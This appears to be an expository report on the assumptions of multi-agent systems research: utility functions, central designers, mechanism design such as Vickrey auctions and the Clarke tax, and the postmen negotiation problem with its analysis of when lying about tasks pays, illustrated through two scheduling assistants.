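# What multi-agent systems research assumes about utilities, coordination and testing, and whether the assumptions hold in open deployment

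## What multi-agent systems research assumes

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. The agents can be robots in a warehouse, programs that bid in an auction, or assistants that do tasks for different people. Researchers began to treat such systems as a separate subject around 1980, when the first workshop on distributed artificial intelligence took place at MIT.

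Researchers have never quite agreed on what counts as an agent. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) acknowledges this and offers a working definition: a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. The flexibility requirement excludes a thermostat, which senses and acts without help but takes no initiative and does not interact with other systems.

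Much of the research assumes that each agent maximises a known utility function, that some central party designs, trains or coordinates the system, and that a small, well-defined test domain (a game, simulator or benchmark) is enough to judge the agents. Researchers never held these assumptions uniformly. One of the field's two historical branches began with systems that had no central designer. The word "central" also has at least four meanings that are easy to confuse.

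### Two assistants and a meeting

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a software assistant, and the two assistants have to find a time for one meeting. Three slots are possible. Meeting at 9:00 would require Ana to move something important, 11:00 would require Ben to do the same, and 14:00 would require each of them to move something minor. The meeting is worth 4 points to each person, minus 3 for moving an important item or 1 for moving a minor one. Both people get 0 if the assistants write down different times.

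| Slot | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 11:00 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 14:00 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana's column is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that one can describe an agent's choices as maximising the expected number. Ana has probably never put a number on moving a dentist's appointment, so somebody has to do it for her, or the assistant has to guess, before the theory applies.

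*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind for assistants that run on large language models. Each agent keeps a private calendar, meetings arrive one after another, and all participants in a meeting must put it in the same slot. Moving an errand carries a penalty of 1, 2 or 3 points in the harder version, and moving an earlier meeting carries a penalty of 1 point for each calendar it affects. The main experiments use five agents, 16 slots and five meetings with three participants each. No agent can see another's calendar or impose a time. The researchers can see every calendar, so they run a solver over all of them at once to find the complete schedule with the lowest total penalty, then measure how far the agents fall short of it. For Ana and Ben, such a solver would pick 14:00.

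### The stochastic game

Most research on learning among several agents works with one formal model, the stochastic game or Markov game. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, define it as a tuple (N, S, A, R, T):

- N is the set of agents, here the two assistants.
- S is the set of states. In each state the agents face a one-round game, which game theorists call a stage game. Here a state is the content of both calendars together with the meeting that needs a slot.
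- A lists the actions of each agent, such as the slots it can write the meeting into. One action from every agent makes up a joint action a.
- R contains one reward function per agent. Rᵢ(s, a) is the number that agent i receives when the joint action a occurs in state s.
- T is the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action. Once Ana and Ben have a meeting at 14:00, the next request meets fuller calendars.

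A strategy prescribes an action, or a lottery over actions, after every possible history of play. To compare strategies, researchers also have to combine rewards over time. In a game of fixed length, they can use the sum or the average. In an endless game, they use either the long-run average or a discounted sum, δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …, where a δ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The model reduces to a Markov decision problem (the standard setting of single-agent reinforcement learning) when there is only one agent, and to a repeated game when there is only one stage game.

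The assumption of a known utility function enters through R. The model needs a number for every agent in every situation but doesn't specify where the numbers come from (decision theorists derive them from axioms about consistent preferences). Treating the function as known is a further assumption. Shoham and colleagues point out that one must still specify whether the agents know the game at all, and whether they see one another's actions or only their own rewards. They restrict their own discussion to known, fully observable games, in which only the other agents' strategies are uncertain. Ana's assistant knows less than that, since half of the state and all of Ben's reward function are hidden from it. Game theorists have models for such cases, in which each agent holds a probability distribution over what the others might want. The analyst must then know the distribution instead of the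 utilities, which is a weaker requirement.

The assumption of a central party enters through the choice of strategies and through N, although no symbol in the tuple stands for such a party. A company that owns both assistants can choose the pair of strategies as a single decision, but if the assistants have different owners, nobody can. N is a fixed list of agents that somebody has drawn up, so a third assistant, from a firm that neither Ana nor Ben has heard of, cannot join halfway through.

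The test domain is the triple S, A and T. A researcher has to write these down before anyone can prove a theorem or record a score, and the result then holds for the game as written. People with real calendars answer late, forget to mention things and change their minds. Whether success with 16 slots carries over to them depends on how closely the test domain resembles real scheduling, which has to be studied empirically because it can't be derived from the formalism.

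### Common, opposed and mixed interests

How much the theory can establish depends on how the agents' rewards are related. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this relationship to group learning algorithms into three settings: cooperative, where the agents share one long-term return; competitive, where their returns usually sum to zero; and mixed, where their returns are general-sum.

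In a common-payoff game, every agent has the same reward function. If Ana and Ben work for a firm that cares only about total disruption, both assistants should use the last column of the table, and 14:00 is best for everyone. The lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* compare solving such a game to solving a single-agent problem, since the task is to find the combination of strategies with the highest common value. Agents can still have trouble coordinating when several combinations are equally good. *Game Theory Course*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. They can pass safely on the left or the right, as long as both pick the same side.

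In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Jackson and colleagues prefer the name constant-sum, because it makes no difference whether the payoffs add up to zero or to some other fixed number. The meeting becomes a constant-sum game if 14:00 is no longer an option and the meeting is certain to take place. The payoffs then add up to 5 either way, so every point Ana gains is a point Ben loses.

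The original table is a general-sum game, in which the two sides both want to meet but disagree about when. Here "the best solution" no longer has a single meaning, and the slides list several rival standards, including the sum of utilities, fairness, and Pareto optimality (no agent could do better without another doing worse). The dominant standard in the literature is equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If Ben's assistant is going to write 9:00, Ana's gets 1 by writing 9:00 and 0 by writing anything else, so agreement on 9:00 is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is agreement on 11:00 or 14:00. The concept does not help the assistants choose among the three, and two perfectly rational assistants might each hold out for their own user's favourite.

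Shoham and colleagues had further doubts about equilibrium as a guide to complex games. In one of their examples, the row player earns more from Down than from Up whatever the column player does. A column player who expects Down answers with Left, and the payoffs are 2 and 1. If the row player instead keeps choosing Up, forgoing a point every round, an attentive column player will learn to answer with Right, and the payoffs rise to 3 and 2. The row player has taught the other to behave in a way that benefits both, which an analysis of a single round would miss. Their other example is rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium is to pick each throw at random with equal probability, but nobody wins tournaments that way. The winner among 495 entrants at a 2005 tournament in Toronto attributed the victory to reading opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues still considered equilibrium useful.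 They thought it more informative the simpler the game played each round and the longer it is repeated, and noted that computed approximations had helped with poker.

Their account of learning methods as of 2006 is more worrying for agents with different owners. Techniques from single-agent reinforcement learning had carried over well to repeated games with zero-sum or common payoffs, but less well to general-sum stochastic games. Ana's and Ben's assistants are in a general-sum game.

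### How the field split

Early researchers in distributed problem solving wanted several programs to work together on problems that were too large for one machine or whose parts were in different places. In the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, for instance, each node in a network detected vehicles in its own area by sound, and the nodes had to combine their local maps into one map of all movements. The researchers judged the network as a whole by how quickly it found the right answer and how well it coped with lost messages and failed nodes. Since they had programmed the nodes, they assumed the nodes would share their information and report it truthfully.

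*Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (Durfee and Rosenschein, 1994) describes how a second group of researchers came to doubt that agents would simply do as they are told. Because agents might lie, refuse or bargain, the group borrowed from economics and game theory the assumption that an agent is rational, meaning that it tries to maximise its own payoff. The group then asked under what conditions such agents would tell the truth, keep agreements or share a resource fairly. This work took the name "multi-agent systems", which soon spread to the entire field, as Durfee and Rosenschein were already complaining in 1994. This report therefore calls the second group's work "multi-agent systems proper".

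They associate distributed problem solving with three assumptions. The first is benevolence, meaning that agents help one another whenever they can. In the Contract Net, an early protocol for sharing out tasks, agents respond to a task announcement with honest estimates of how well they could do the task, and they don't pay one another. Benevolence does not guarantee good coordination. An important task may go unclaimed because a suitable agent is busy with work that others could have done.

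The second assumption is that agents have common goals. This explains the assumed benevolence, since agents that value the same result will all contribute to it. But it is hard to say how detailed the agreement has to be. Both sides in a labour dispute want a contract, for example, but with very different terms. Durfee and Rosenschein ask whether a system that represents both sides counts as distributed problem solving, and leave the question open.

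The third assumption, a centralised designer, includes the other two, because a single designer would naturally build common goals and helpfulness into every agent. Like them, it is a matter of degree. If a legislative body sets laws that every agent must obey, but quite different agents otherwise come and go with their own plans, it is unclear whether that body counts as a common designer. The paper finds no clear point at which one kind of system turns into the other. It adds that an observer could not tell the two apart by watching, because benevolent agents can work at cross purposes by accident.

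For that reason, Durfee and Rosenschein suggested that the labels "distributed problem solving" and "multi-agent systems" might fit research programmes better than systems. Researchers in distributed problem solving hold the agents fixed and vary the environment: messages get lost, tasks arrive at odd times, sensors fail. Multi-agent systems researchers do the reverse, and the agents they consider include ones that manipulate and deceive. They usually simplify the real problem, since it is not what interests them. Durfee and Rosenschein thought almost any project would fall mainly on one side, because varying too much at once would rule out systematic study. This is sensible in a laboratory, but it means that neither branch set out to examine what happens in open deployment, where unfamiliar agents meet in an unfamiliar environment.

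### Four meanings of "central"

Research on distributed problem solving, unlike research on multi-agent systems proper, assumed a central designer, meaning a single party that can set the goals and behaviour of every agent before the system runs. The split is often described as centralised versus decentralised, but those labels obscure this difference.

A central designer need not use centralised training, in which agents train together with information they will not have when they act. The designer could instead write every agent's rules by hand. In centralised training, a firm might give scheduling agents full views of one another's calendars, then deploy each with a view of only its own. The idea belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning and was not among the assumptions Durfee and Rosenschein used to tell the branches apart.

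A central coordinator assigns work to the other agents, or directs them, while the system runs. *ScheduleMe* (Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues, 2025) describes a calendar assistant in which a supervisory agent directs several specialised agents on behalf of a user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a single agent that collects several people's availability and finds a slot for all of them, so there are no separate assistants that could disagree. Distributed problem solving did not require a coordinator. In the Contract Net, any agent can announce a task and award it. In an early study of air traffic control, which Jennings and colleagues recount, aircraft on conflicting courses chose one aircraft to plan for all of them, so the coordinator changed from case to case. One of the conventional protocols that Zou and colleagues use for comparison works similarly. Each participant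 sends the meeting's initiator its cost for every slot, and the initiator picks the slot with the lowest cost. The initiator therefore sees everyone's costs.

A single body can also set the rules and leave the agents to pursue their own ends within them. Such a set of rules, for example an auction, is called a mechanism, and it turns the agents' messages into an outcome. Research on multi-agent systems proper relied heavily on this kind of central body. Researchers designed payments and protocols to make honesty worthwhile for self-interested agents, which assumes that somebody has the authority to impose the payments. An auction also needs an auctioneer to do a small amount of coordination at run time.

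| Kind of centre | Distributed problem solving | Multi-agent systems proper |
|---|---|---|
| One designer of all agents | Assumed | Not assumed |
| One training process | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |
| One coordinator at run time | Optional, sometimes temporary | Only where a mechanism needs an operator |
| One body that sets the rules | Assumed, since the designer also writes the protocols | Assumed wherever researchers design a mechanism |

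The branch of research without a central designer still relied on some form of centralization. Evidence that a central coordinator improves a team's results doesn't directly show whether agents need a common designer, and a system with neither may still depend on an agreed rulebook.

### Openness in the 1990s

An open system is one that agents built by different parties can enter and leave without a common designer's approval. Researchers in the 1990s anticipated the difficulty such systems would pose, mainly because of the internet. Jennings and colleagues pointed out that when different organisations or individuals build the agents, nobody can assume a common goal, and an agent may refuse a request that does not serve its goals. They contrasted this with ordinary software objects, which run whatever method another object invokes.

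Jennings and colleagues named two practical obstacles, which were getting agents to find one another and getting them to understand one another. Researchers had proposed helping agents find one another through middle agents, which work like a telephone directory or a broker. Early experiments suggested that systems with brokers adapted faster when agents came and went quickly, but were more exposed to certain failures. Several languages could mark a message as a request or a statement, but how agents might share the meaning of its content remained an open problem. Jennings and colleagues also criticized the game theory of the time for treating utilities as common knowledge and agents as omniscient, whereas in real negotiations utilities are private, several criteria matter at once and nobody knows everything.

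*Reflections on the Nature of Multi-Agent Coordination* (Lesser, 1998) lists infrastructure for large numbers of agents in open environments among the field's key challenges. Lesser, who had been building multi-agent systems for some 25 years, expected agent societies to contain heterogeneous agents from many designers, and expected the line between self-interested and cooperative agents to blur. Under enough uncertainty, a self-interested agent benefits from helping others that may have something useful to offer later. A cooperative agent often finds it impractical to work out what is best for everyone, so it falls back on its local task. Lesser conceded that this view was partly speculative because nobody had experience with systems of that size. He proposed a general coordination layer around each agent, which would require every designer to add a module describing the agent's goals, methods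 and needs in a standard form. This considerably relaxes the assumption of a common designer, but still assumes a common framework and accurate descriptions.

### What language-model agents change

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and uses tools to pursue a task. These agents have revived some of the field's old ambitions. In *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) recalls that the field first envisaged a team of experts cooperating on a problem too hard for any one of them, and sees this realised in Google DeepMind's research system, co-Scientist. Wooldridge also notes that two standards have spread rapidly: MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which lets agents exchange messages. Both standards address the practical side of the interoperability problem that Jennings and colleagues described.

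A programmer in the 1990s wrote an agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly and could look them up afterwards. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language-model agent's behaviour instead comes from its pretraining, as refined by prompts, memory and tools, and that what it has absorbed is hard to inspect. According to *Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), model-based classical methods typically assume a clear objective and a system that can be modelled, which lets researchers prove stability. Agents built on large models cope with a wider range of situations but lack such proofs, so Wang and colleagues regard them as an addition to the classical methods, not a replacement.

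Training has changed as well. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) objects that developers mostly train language models individually to answer users, then get them to cooperate by scripting roles and adding an orchestrator. On this account, the orchestrator makes up for the lack of joint training. The agents also communicate in ordinary language, which is more flexible but more ambiguous than the older message formats. Ana's and Ben's assistants may even run on the same model from the same company. They would then share a training history without having trained together, and would still answer to different people, a combination that fits neither branch's description.

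It is also not obvious that such an agent has a utility function in the sense that the stochastic game requires. In pilot runs of their calendar test, Zou and colleagues found that models often treated costs of 1, 2 and 3 as much the same, so they showed the agents 1, 10 and 100 instead and converted back to the original scale for scoring. An agent that minimised the total cost it was shown would sometimes choose differently on the two scales. If it had to move either one medium errand or three low-cost ones, it would move the medium errand on the original scale, where the totals are 2 and 3, and the three low-cost errands on the new scale, where the totals are 10 and 3.

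## The case for assuming rational agents and designing the rules

One group of researchers assumed that agents have utility functions in order to deal with a practical problem. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, starts with the example of two pocket organisers, one built by IBM and the other by Apple. The devices will have to schedule meetings with each other, each on behalf of its own user, but neither company can make the other's device cooperate. New models that neither company has seen will also keep arriving. The companies can, however, meet in advance and agree on rules for how their devices negotiate.

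The lecture describes a standards committee in which one engineer wants quick agreements even if they are not optimal, another wants a protocol that manipulative agents cannot exploit, and a third cares most about the average benefit. The researcher's job is to tell the committee which properties each protocol has and let the members choose. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) lists five properties the committee might want: efficiency, simplicity, symmetry between the agents, no central decision maker at run time, and stability, meaning that no designer gains by departing from the recommended strategy. Stability matters most in an open system. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, also by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, explains that if following the rules benefits each member and not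 only the group, newcomers with different aims have a reason to follow them too.

Other researchers of the time proposed "social laws", rules of conduct that agents obey because their designer built them to. Zlotkin and Rosenschein objected that this requires full control over the agents. Without that control, somebody may do better by breaking a law that everyone else keeps. They accepted that nobody can compel a company to give its agent a particular strategy. A researcher can only offer one, with a proof that no other would serve the company better. That proof requires a utility function, because nobody can show that a strategy is best for an agent without saying what the agent is trying to get.

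They also thought that game theory suited programs better than people. People rarely settle on a complete plan before a negotiation and follow it unchanged, but a program of the 1990s did. Its utilities could be explicit numbers in the code, and the programmer chose its attitude to risk. They admitted that programs, like people, lack the unlimited reasoning power that game theorists often assume.

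### The price of a telephone call

Rosenschein and Zlotkin illustrate the approach with a telephone that collects bids from three long-distance carriers whenever somebody dials and picks the lowest. MCI would accept the call for as little as 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23.

Suppose first that the winner receives the amount it bid. If MCI bids 18, it wins and receives the bare minimum it would accept, so its programmers will look for a better strategy. If they guess that no rival will bid below 22, they might bid 21. AT&T then wins the call at 20, although MCI could have carried it more cheaply. Every carrier has a reason to spend money predicting the others' bids, for instance by finding out which of a rival's switching stations are down, even though this spending doesn't make calls cheaper.

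Suppose instead that the lowest bid still wins, but the winner receives the second-lowest bid, which here is 20 cents. Let c be MCI's minimum price and m the lowest rival bid, which MCI does not know. MCI gains m − c if it wins and nothing if it loses. Its bid affects whether it wins, but not the price it receives if it wins.

- If m is higher than c, MCI wants to win. With m at 20 and c at 18, every bid below 20 wins and earns the same 2 cents. Bidding 19 earns no more than bidding 18, and bidding 21 throws the 2 cents away.
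- If m is lower than c, MCI wants to lose. Suppose a rival bids 10. A bid of 18 loses, as it should, but a bid of 1 wins and obliges MCI to carry the call at 8 cents below its minimum.

Bidding c is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth is the best policy for each participant when the others tell it too. The economist William Vickrey devised the mechanism described here. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examines whether language models bid c in practice, and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines the corresponding question for matching markets.

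The proof requires the rule-writer to know the form of the carriers' utility functions, but not their costs. It assumes that each carrier wants to maximize its payment minus its cost and cares about nothing else. If AT&T also wanted to hurt MCI, and was confident that MCI would bid 18, it could bid 18.5, still lose the call, and cut MCI's payment from 20 to 18.5. Collusion is also a problem. If AT&T agreed to stay out, MCI would receive Sprint's bid of 23. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists collusion among learning agents as a separate research topic.

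Rosenschein and Zlotkin treat the caller's extra 2 cents as the price of these good properties, and expect it to shrink as more carriers join. That comparison favors the original rule, because the caller would pay 18 cents under it only if MCI bid honestly, which MCI has no reason to do.

Search advertising later went through a similar change. Harvard Magazine's *Rationality and Robots* reports that advertisers built robots that bid just enough to keep their place on the page, and the resulting bidding wars overloaded the search engines' software. Google then began to charge advertisers the next-highest bid, and the cycles of rising and collapsing bids settled down. According to the magazine, guessing rivals' bids became less useful, and it made sense for advertisers to be open about what they would pay. The proof above does not guarantee this openness, because it covers a single item and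 search engines sell several positions on a page at once. The second-price rule is also not enough by itself. New Zealand's government had poor results when it used the rule to sell radio spectrum without a minimum price.

### The postmen problem

Agents often have work to exchange and no money to pay for it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, study this with two postmen, A and B. Each starts at the post office with a bag of letters, must deliver them all and must come back. Walking is the only cost, and carrying an extra letter is free. Before setting out, the postmen can swap letters. The analysis begins with four assumptions:

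- Each agent maximises its expected utility. In their later article, Zlotkin and Rosenschein spell out what this involves: the agent prefers a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50.
- Each agent has complete knowledge of everything relevant, including the other's letters.
- There is no history. Agents ignore past and future encounters, so neither can build a reputation or promise a favour for next week.
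- Commitments are verifiable. If A agrees to deliver one of B's letters, B can check whether A did.

A deal is a new division of all the letters, with D_A going to A and D_B to B. If L_A is A's original bag and Cost gives the length of the shortest round trip for a set of letters, then

Utility_A = Cost(L_A) − Cost(D_A).

An agent that would have walked five miles alone and now walks three has a utility of 2. The postmen problem is neat largely because anyone with the map and the letters can compute this number, whereas there is no comparable number for Ana's dentist's appointment.

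If the agents fail to agree, each delivers its own letters and gets a utility of 0. They consider only deals that give each agent a utility of at least 0 and that can't be improved for one agent without harming the other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call these deals the negotiation set and show that it always contains at least one deal.

The agents settle on one of them through a concession protocol. At each step, both propose a deal at the same time. An agent may repeat its previous proposal or ask for less, but it may never ask for more. They agree as soon as one agent offers the other at least as much as the other was demanding, with a coin toss to break ties. If both agents repeat their proposals in the same step, the negotiation fails, so the process cannot go on forever.

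This leaves open who should give way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use a measure due to the economist Frederik Zeuthen:

Risk_A = (A's utility from its own offer − A's utility from B's offer) ÷ A's utility from its own offer.

The numerator is what A would lose by accepting B's offer, and the denominator is what A would lose if the talks collapsed. Suppose A's offer would give A 6 and B 1, while B's offer would give A 3 and B 4. A's risk is (6 − 3)/6, or one half, so A should hold out only if it thinks B's chance of also refusing to move is at most one half. B's risk is (4 − 1)/4, or three quarters. Compared with B, A has more to lose from a breakdown relative to what it would gain by holding out, so A should concede. Under Zeuthen's strategy, an agent concedes whenever its risk is no higher than the other's, and concedes just enough that the other must move next.

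Algebra shows that A's risk is lower than B's exactly when the product of the two utilities is lower under A's offer than under B's. In the example, the products are 6 × 1 = 6 for A's offer and 3 × 4 = 12 for B's. The agent whose offer has the smaller product concedes at each step, so the talks move towards the deal with the largest product. John Harsanyi had proved that two agents who follow Zeuthen's strategy reach this deal. The mathematician John Nash had already proposed it as the fair solution to a bargaining problem.

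If the two risks are equal at the last step and B knows that A is about to concede, B does better by standing still, so the strategy is not an equilibrium. A company that learned how its rival's agent worked could exploit this. To fix it, Zlotkin and Rosenschein have each agent decide at random whether to concede at that point. This restores equilibrium but leaves a chance that neither concedes and both walk their full routes.

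Allowing lotteries removes the difficulty. In a mixed deal, the agents divide the letters into two bags and toss a weighted coin to decide who takes which. Zeuthen's strategy is then an equilibrium without modification, and the agents end up with equal utilities. They can always reach this result with an "all-or-nothing" deal, in which one agent delivers everything and the other stays at the post office. Lotteries require a stronger assumption about utility, however. Besides valuing deals by the distance saved, an agent must treat an even chance of walking eight miles or none as exactly as good as walking four. Timing can also change the result. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that the negotiation set would be completely different if both agents had to wait at the post office until every letter was delivered.

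### Hiding a letter

Without complete knowledge, the agents still know the map but can't see each other's letters, so they first announce their letters and then negotiate as if the announcements were true. Whether an agent can gain from a false announcement depends on the kind of deal the rules allow.

The streets in the example form a ring of eight places, a to h, each one unit from the next, with the post office at a. A has letters for b and f, and B has one for e, on the far side of the ring. Each would walk 8 units alone, but a single 8-unit trip round the ring delivers everything. If both are honest, they toss a fair coin and the loser makes that trip. Each therefore expects to walk 4 units instead of 8, which gives a utility of 4.

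Suppose A hides its letter for b and announces only the one for f, so that its own work appears to be a walk of 6. Under pure deals, which assign the letters without a lottery, the agents cannot agree that A should deliver to e, because A would then walk 8 when it supposedly needs to walk only 6. B has to go to e in any case and passes f on the way round. The only deal left in the negotiation set is that B delivers both letters. A then secretly walks to b and back, a distance of 2, and has a utility of 8 − 2 = 6. Hiding the letter has raised A's utility from 4 to 6, and B cannot discover the lie.

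Under mixed deals, however, the same lie lowers A's utility. The agents agree that A will deliver to both e and f with probability p, chosen so that their apparent utilities are equal. A appears to gain 6 − 8p and B gains 8p, which gives p = 3/8. With probability 3/8, A walks the whole ring and delivers its hidden letter on the way. With probability 5/8, A avoids the deliveries to e and f but still has to walk 2 units to b to deliver the hidden letter. Its expected walk is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25, so its utility is 3.75, compared with 4 if it had been honest.

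The lie lowers A's chance of the long walk from one half to three eighths, which saves one unit on average. But the separate trip to b adds 1.25 units on average, so A does worse by lying. Under pure deals, the lie had let A avoid the shared work altogether. Changing only the set of deals on offer removed the gain from lying, without anyone inspecting A's bag or reprogramming A.

### Lies that survive the change of rule

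An agent can also invent a letter. In Rosenschein and Zlotkin's example, both agents have letters for the same two places, which lie in opposite directions, and both would prefer to go to the nearer one. Suppose the places are 2 units and 1 unit away. Honest agents toss a coin for the routes, and each saves 3 units of travel on average. If A claims to have another letter for a place 3 units beyond the nearer one, B will not accept that route under pure deals, because it would be longer than delivering all of B's own letters. A takes the route, turns back at the nearer place and saves 4 units.

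With an all-or-nothing deal, this "phantom" letter leaves A worse off. A has claimed 12 units of work to B's 6, so the agents can gain equally only if A delivers everything with probability 3/4, which raises A's expected walk from 3 to 4.5. There is also a one-in-four chance that B gets the job, asks for the letter and finds that it does not exist, so a heavy enough penalty deters the lie even where A might otherwise benefit from it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved in 1989 that, if the agents always settle on an all-or-nothing deal, no lie is both profitable and safe from discovery.

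That analysis considered hidden letters and phantom letters. The later papers add the "decoy", an invented letter that the agent can write on the spot if anyone asks for it. An agent can still gain by using a decoy. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1996 article describes a map where this happens, with seven places in a ring and a short cut across it through an eighth, h. A would walk 6 alone, using the short cut, and B would walk 4. One trip round the ring does both jobs for 7, so honest agents save 3 between them, or 1.5 each. If A pretends to have a letter for h, its announced work is still 6, since it passes h anyway, but the combined job appears to take 9. The apparent saving drops to 1, and A's chance of doing the whole job falls from 9/14 to 11/18. If A does get the job, it ignores the decoy and walks 7. Its utility rises from 1.5 to about 1.7, while B's falls to 0.5, so B loses far more from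 the lie than A gains.

Which lies can be profitable depends on how the costs of tasks combine. A domain is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. The postmen problem meets this condition only because the postmen must return to the post office. Without the return trip, two addresses one unit from the post office in opposite directions would cost 1 each to visit separately but 3 to visit together. A domain is concave if adding a task to a large set never costs more than adding it to part of that set. Queries to a shared database, where agents can reuse one another's partial results, are concave. A domain is modular if the cost of two sets together is the sum of their costs minus the cost of any overlap, as when agents divide up faxes to send and pay only for each connection. In the table, "can pay" means a lie is profitable in at least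 some encounters.

| Domain | Deals allowed | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive (postmen) | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive (postmen) | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays with a high enough penalty | Can pay |
| Subadditive (postmen) | Any mixed deal | Can pay | Never pays with a high enough penalty | Can pay |
| Concave (database) | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
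| Concave (database) | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Concave (database) | Any mixed deal | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular (faxes) | Pure | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular (faxes) | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular (faxes) | Any mixed deal | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |

The table shows that hiding a task can benefit an agent even in modular domains, unless the rules restrict agents to all-or-nothing deals. This contradicts Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1989 conjecture that lies would be useless under mixed deals in general. A committee that read only the first paper might have chosen a protocol that was too permissive. The table is still what the committee in the lecture needs, because if its members can establish that their domain is concave, they can adopt all-or-nothing deals and stop worrying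 about lies over tasks.

### Ana and Ben's meeting

Rosenschein and Zlotkin mention a concern raised in a newspaper article that a scheduling agent might invent an appointment to force a meeting into the slot its owner prefers. They reply that good rules can sometimes make such a lie pointless. Ana's and Ben's assistants have the same incentive to lie, but the theorem about concave domains does not cover them. It applies to task-oriented domains, in which every agent could finish its work alone and can only benefit from the others, whereas Ana cannot hold the meeting without Ben. Rosenschein and Zlotkin acknowledge that lying is harder to prevent in the more general domains where agents can get in one another's way.

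*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a caution against overselling mechanism design. According to the theorem, no reasonable rule for choosing among three or more alternatives can make honesty the best policy in every case unless it lets one participant dictate the outcome. Ana and Ben, for example, have three slots. If the rules choose a slot from their assistants' rankings and must work for any rankings, either someone will sometimes gain by misreporting or one of the two will always get their way.

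Payments can remove the incentive to lie, but the participants lose what they pay. Zlotkin and Rosenschein discuss the Clarke tax, under which each participant pays for the loss that its report causes the others. Suppose Ana values slots at 9:00, 11:00 and 14:00 at 1, 4 and 3 points, and Ben values them at 4, 1 and 3. The 14:00 slot has the highest total, so it is chosen. Without Ana's report, Ben would have had the 9:00 slot, worth 4 to him. He now gets 3, so Ana pays 1, and by the same reasoning Ben also pays 1. If Ana's assistant claimed that 11:00 was worth 10 to her, she would get that slot, but her tax would rise to 3, leaving her with 1 point instead of 2. The tax makes honest reporting the best choice, but the payments have to leave the system, because handing them back could revive the incentive to lie. Ana and Ben therefore keep 4 points between them, whereas agreeing on 9:00 without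 a tax would have given them 5. Zlotkin and Rosenschein regard this waste as necessary for stability, and their own protocols avoid it by doing without payments.

Later researchers have reduced what the designer must assume about utilities. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes an auction in which several parties' language models bid to influence a jointly generated text. Each party has a preferred probability distribution over the next piece of text. The designer assumes only a partial order, in which some results count as closer to that distribution than others, rather than a full utility function. Suitable payments can then make honest bidding optimal if and only if raising a bid never moves the result away from the bidder's preferred distribution. Economists are also interested in agents that buy and sell for people, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues see the rapid arrival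 of such transactions as an opportunity for research to shape how markets work.

### Holding some things fixed

The postmen problem assumes an accurate map, no lost messages and only two agents. Such simplifications are typical of multi-agent systems proper. Durfee and Rosenschein summarise in a table what each research programme holds fixed and what it varies.

| | Agents | Environment | System |
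|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent systems proper | Variable | Fixed | Fixed (internal properties) |
| Distributed problem solving | Fixed | Variable | Fixed (external properties) |
| No name | Fixed | Fixed | Variable |

The first column covers what the agents want and can do, and whether the other agents know it. The second covers matters such as whether the environment changes and whether actions have predictable results. In the third, "fixed" means the researchers decide in advance which property they want the system to have. This property can be internal, such as honesty among the agents, or external, such as a quick answer. Durfee and Rosenschein left the bottom row unnamed and speculated that work on artificial life, or even neural networks, might belong there.

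They illustrate the difference with two lines of work on nearly the same task, in which agents build parts of a joint plan separately and then fit them together. In partial global planning, researchers asked how well the agents would cope with delayed or lost messages. Ephrati and Rosenschein ignored delays and asked what would happen if agents were insincere. If one experiment had included both problems and the joint plan had failed, it would have been hard to tell whether a lie or a lost message had caused the failure. In the hidden letter example, the streets, the letters and the definition of utility likewise stay the same in both calculations, so the drop from 6 to 3.75 can only come from the change in the deals allowed.

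This is a good argument for beginning this way but a weaker one for stopping there, because some problems appear only in combination. In the concession protocol, the negotiation ends if neither agent concedes. If messages can get lost, an agent that hears nothing cannot tell a stubborn opponent from a broken connection, and a dishonest opponent could fake a broken connection. Studying either of the named rows alone would not reveal this problem. Durfee and Rosenschein suggest how the two programmes could fit together. One would find the conditions under which self-interested agents interact dependably, and the other would build on those interactions to solve problems. They recommend beginning with the agents' preferences, abilities and rationality when a system is open and has no reliable standard protocols, and using distributed problem solving to manage a computer network under one owner.

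### Classical concepts and language models

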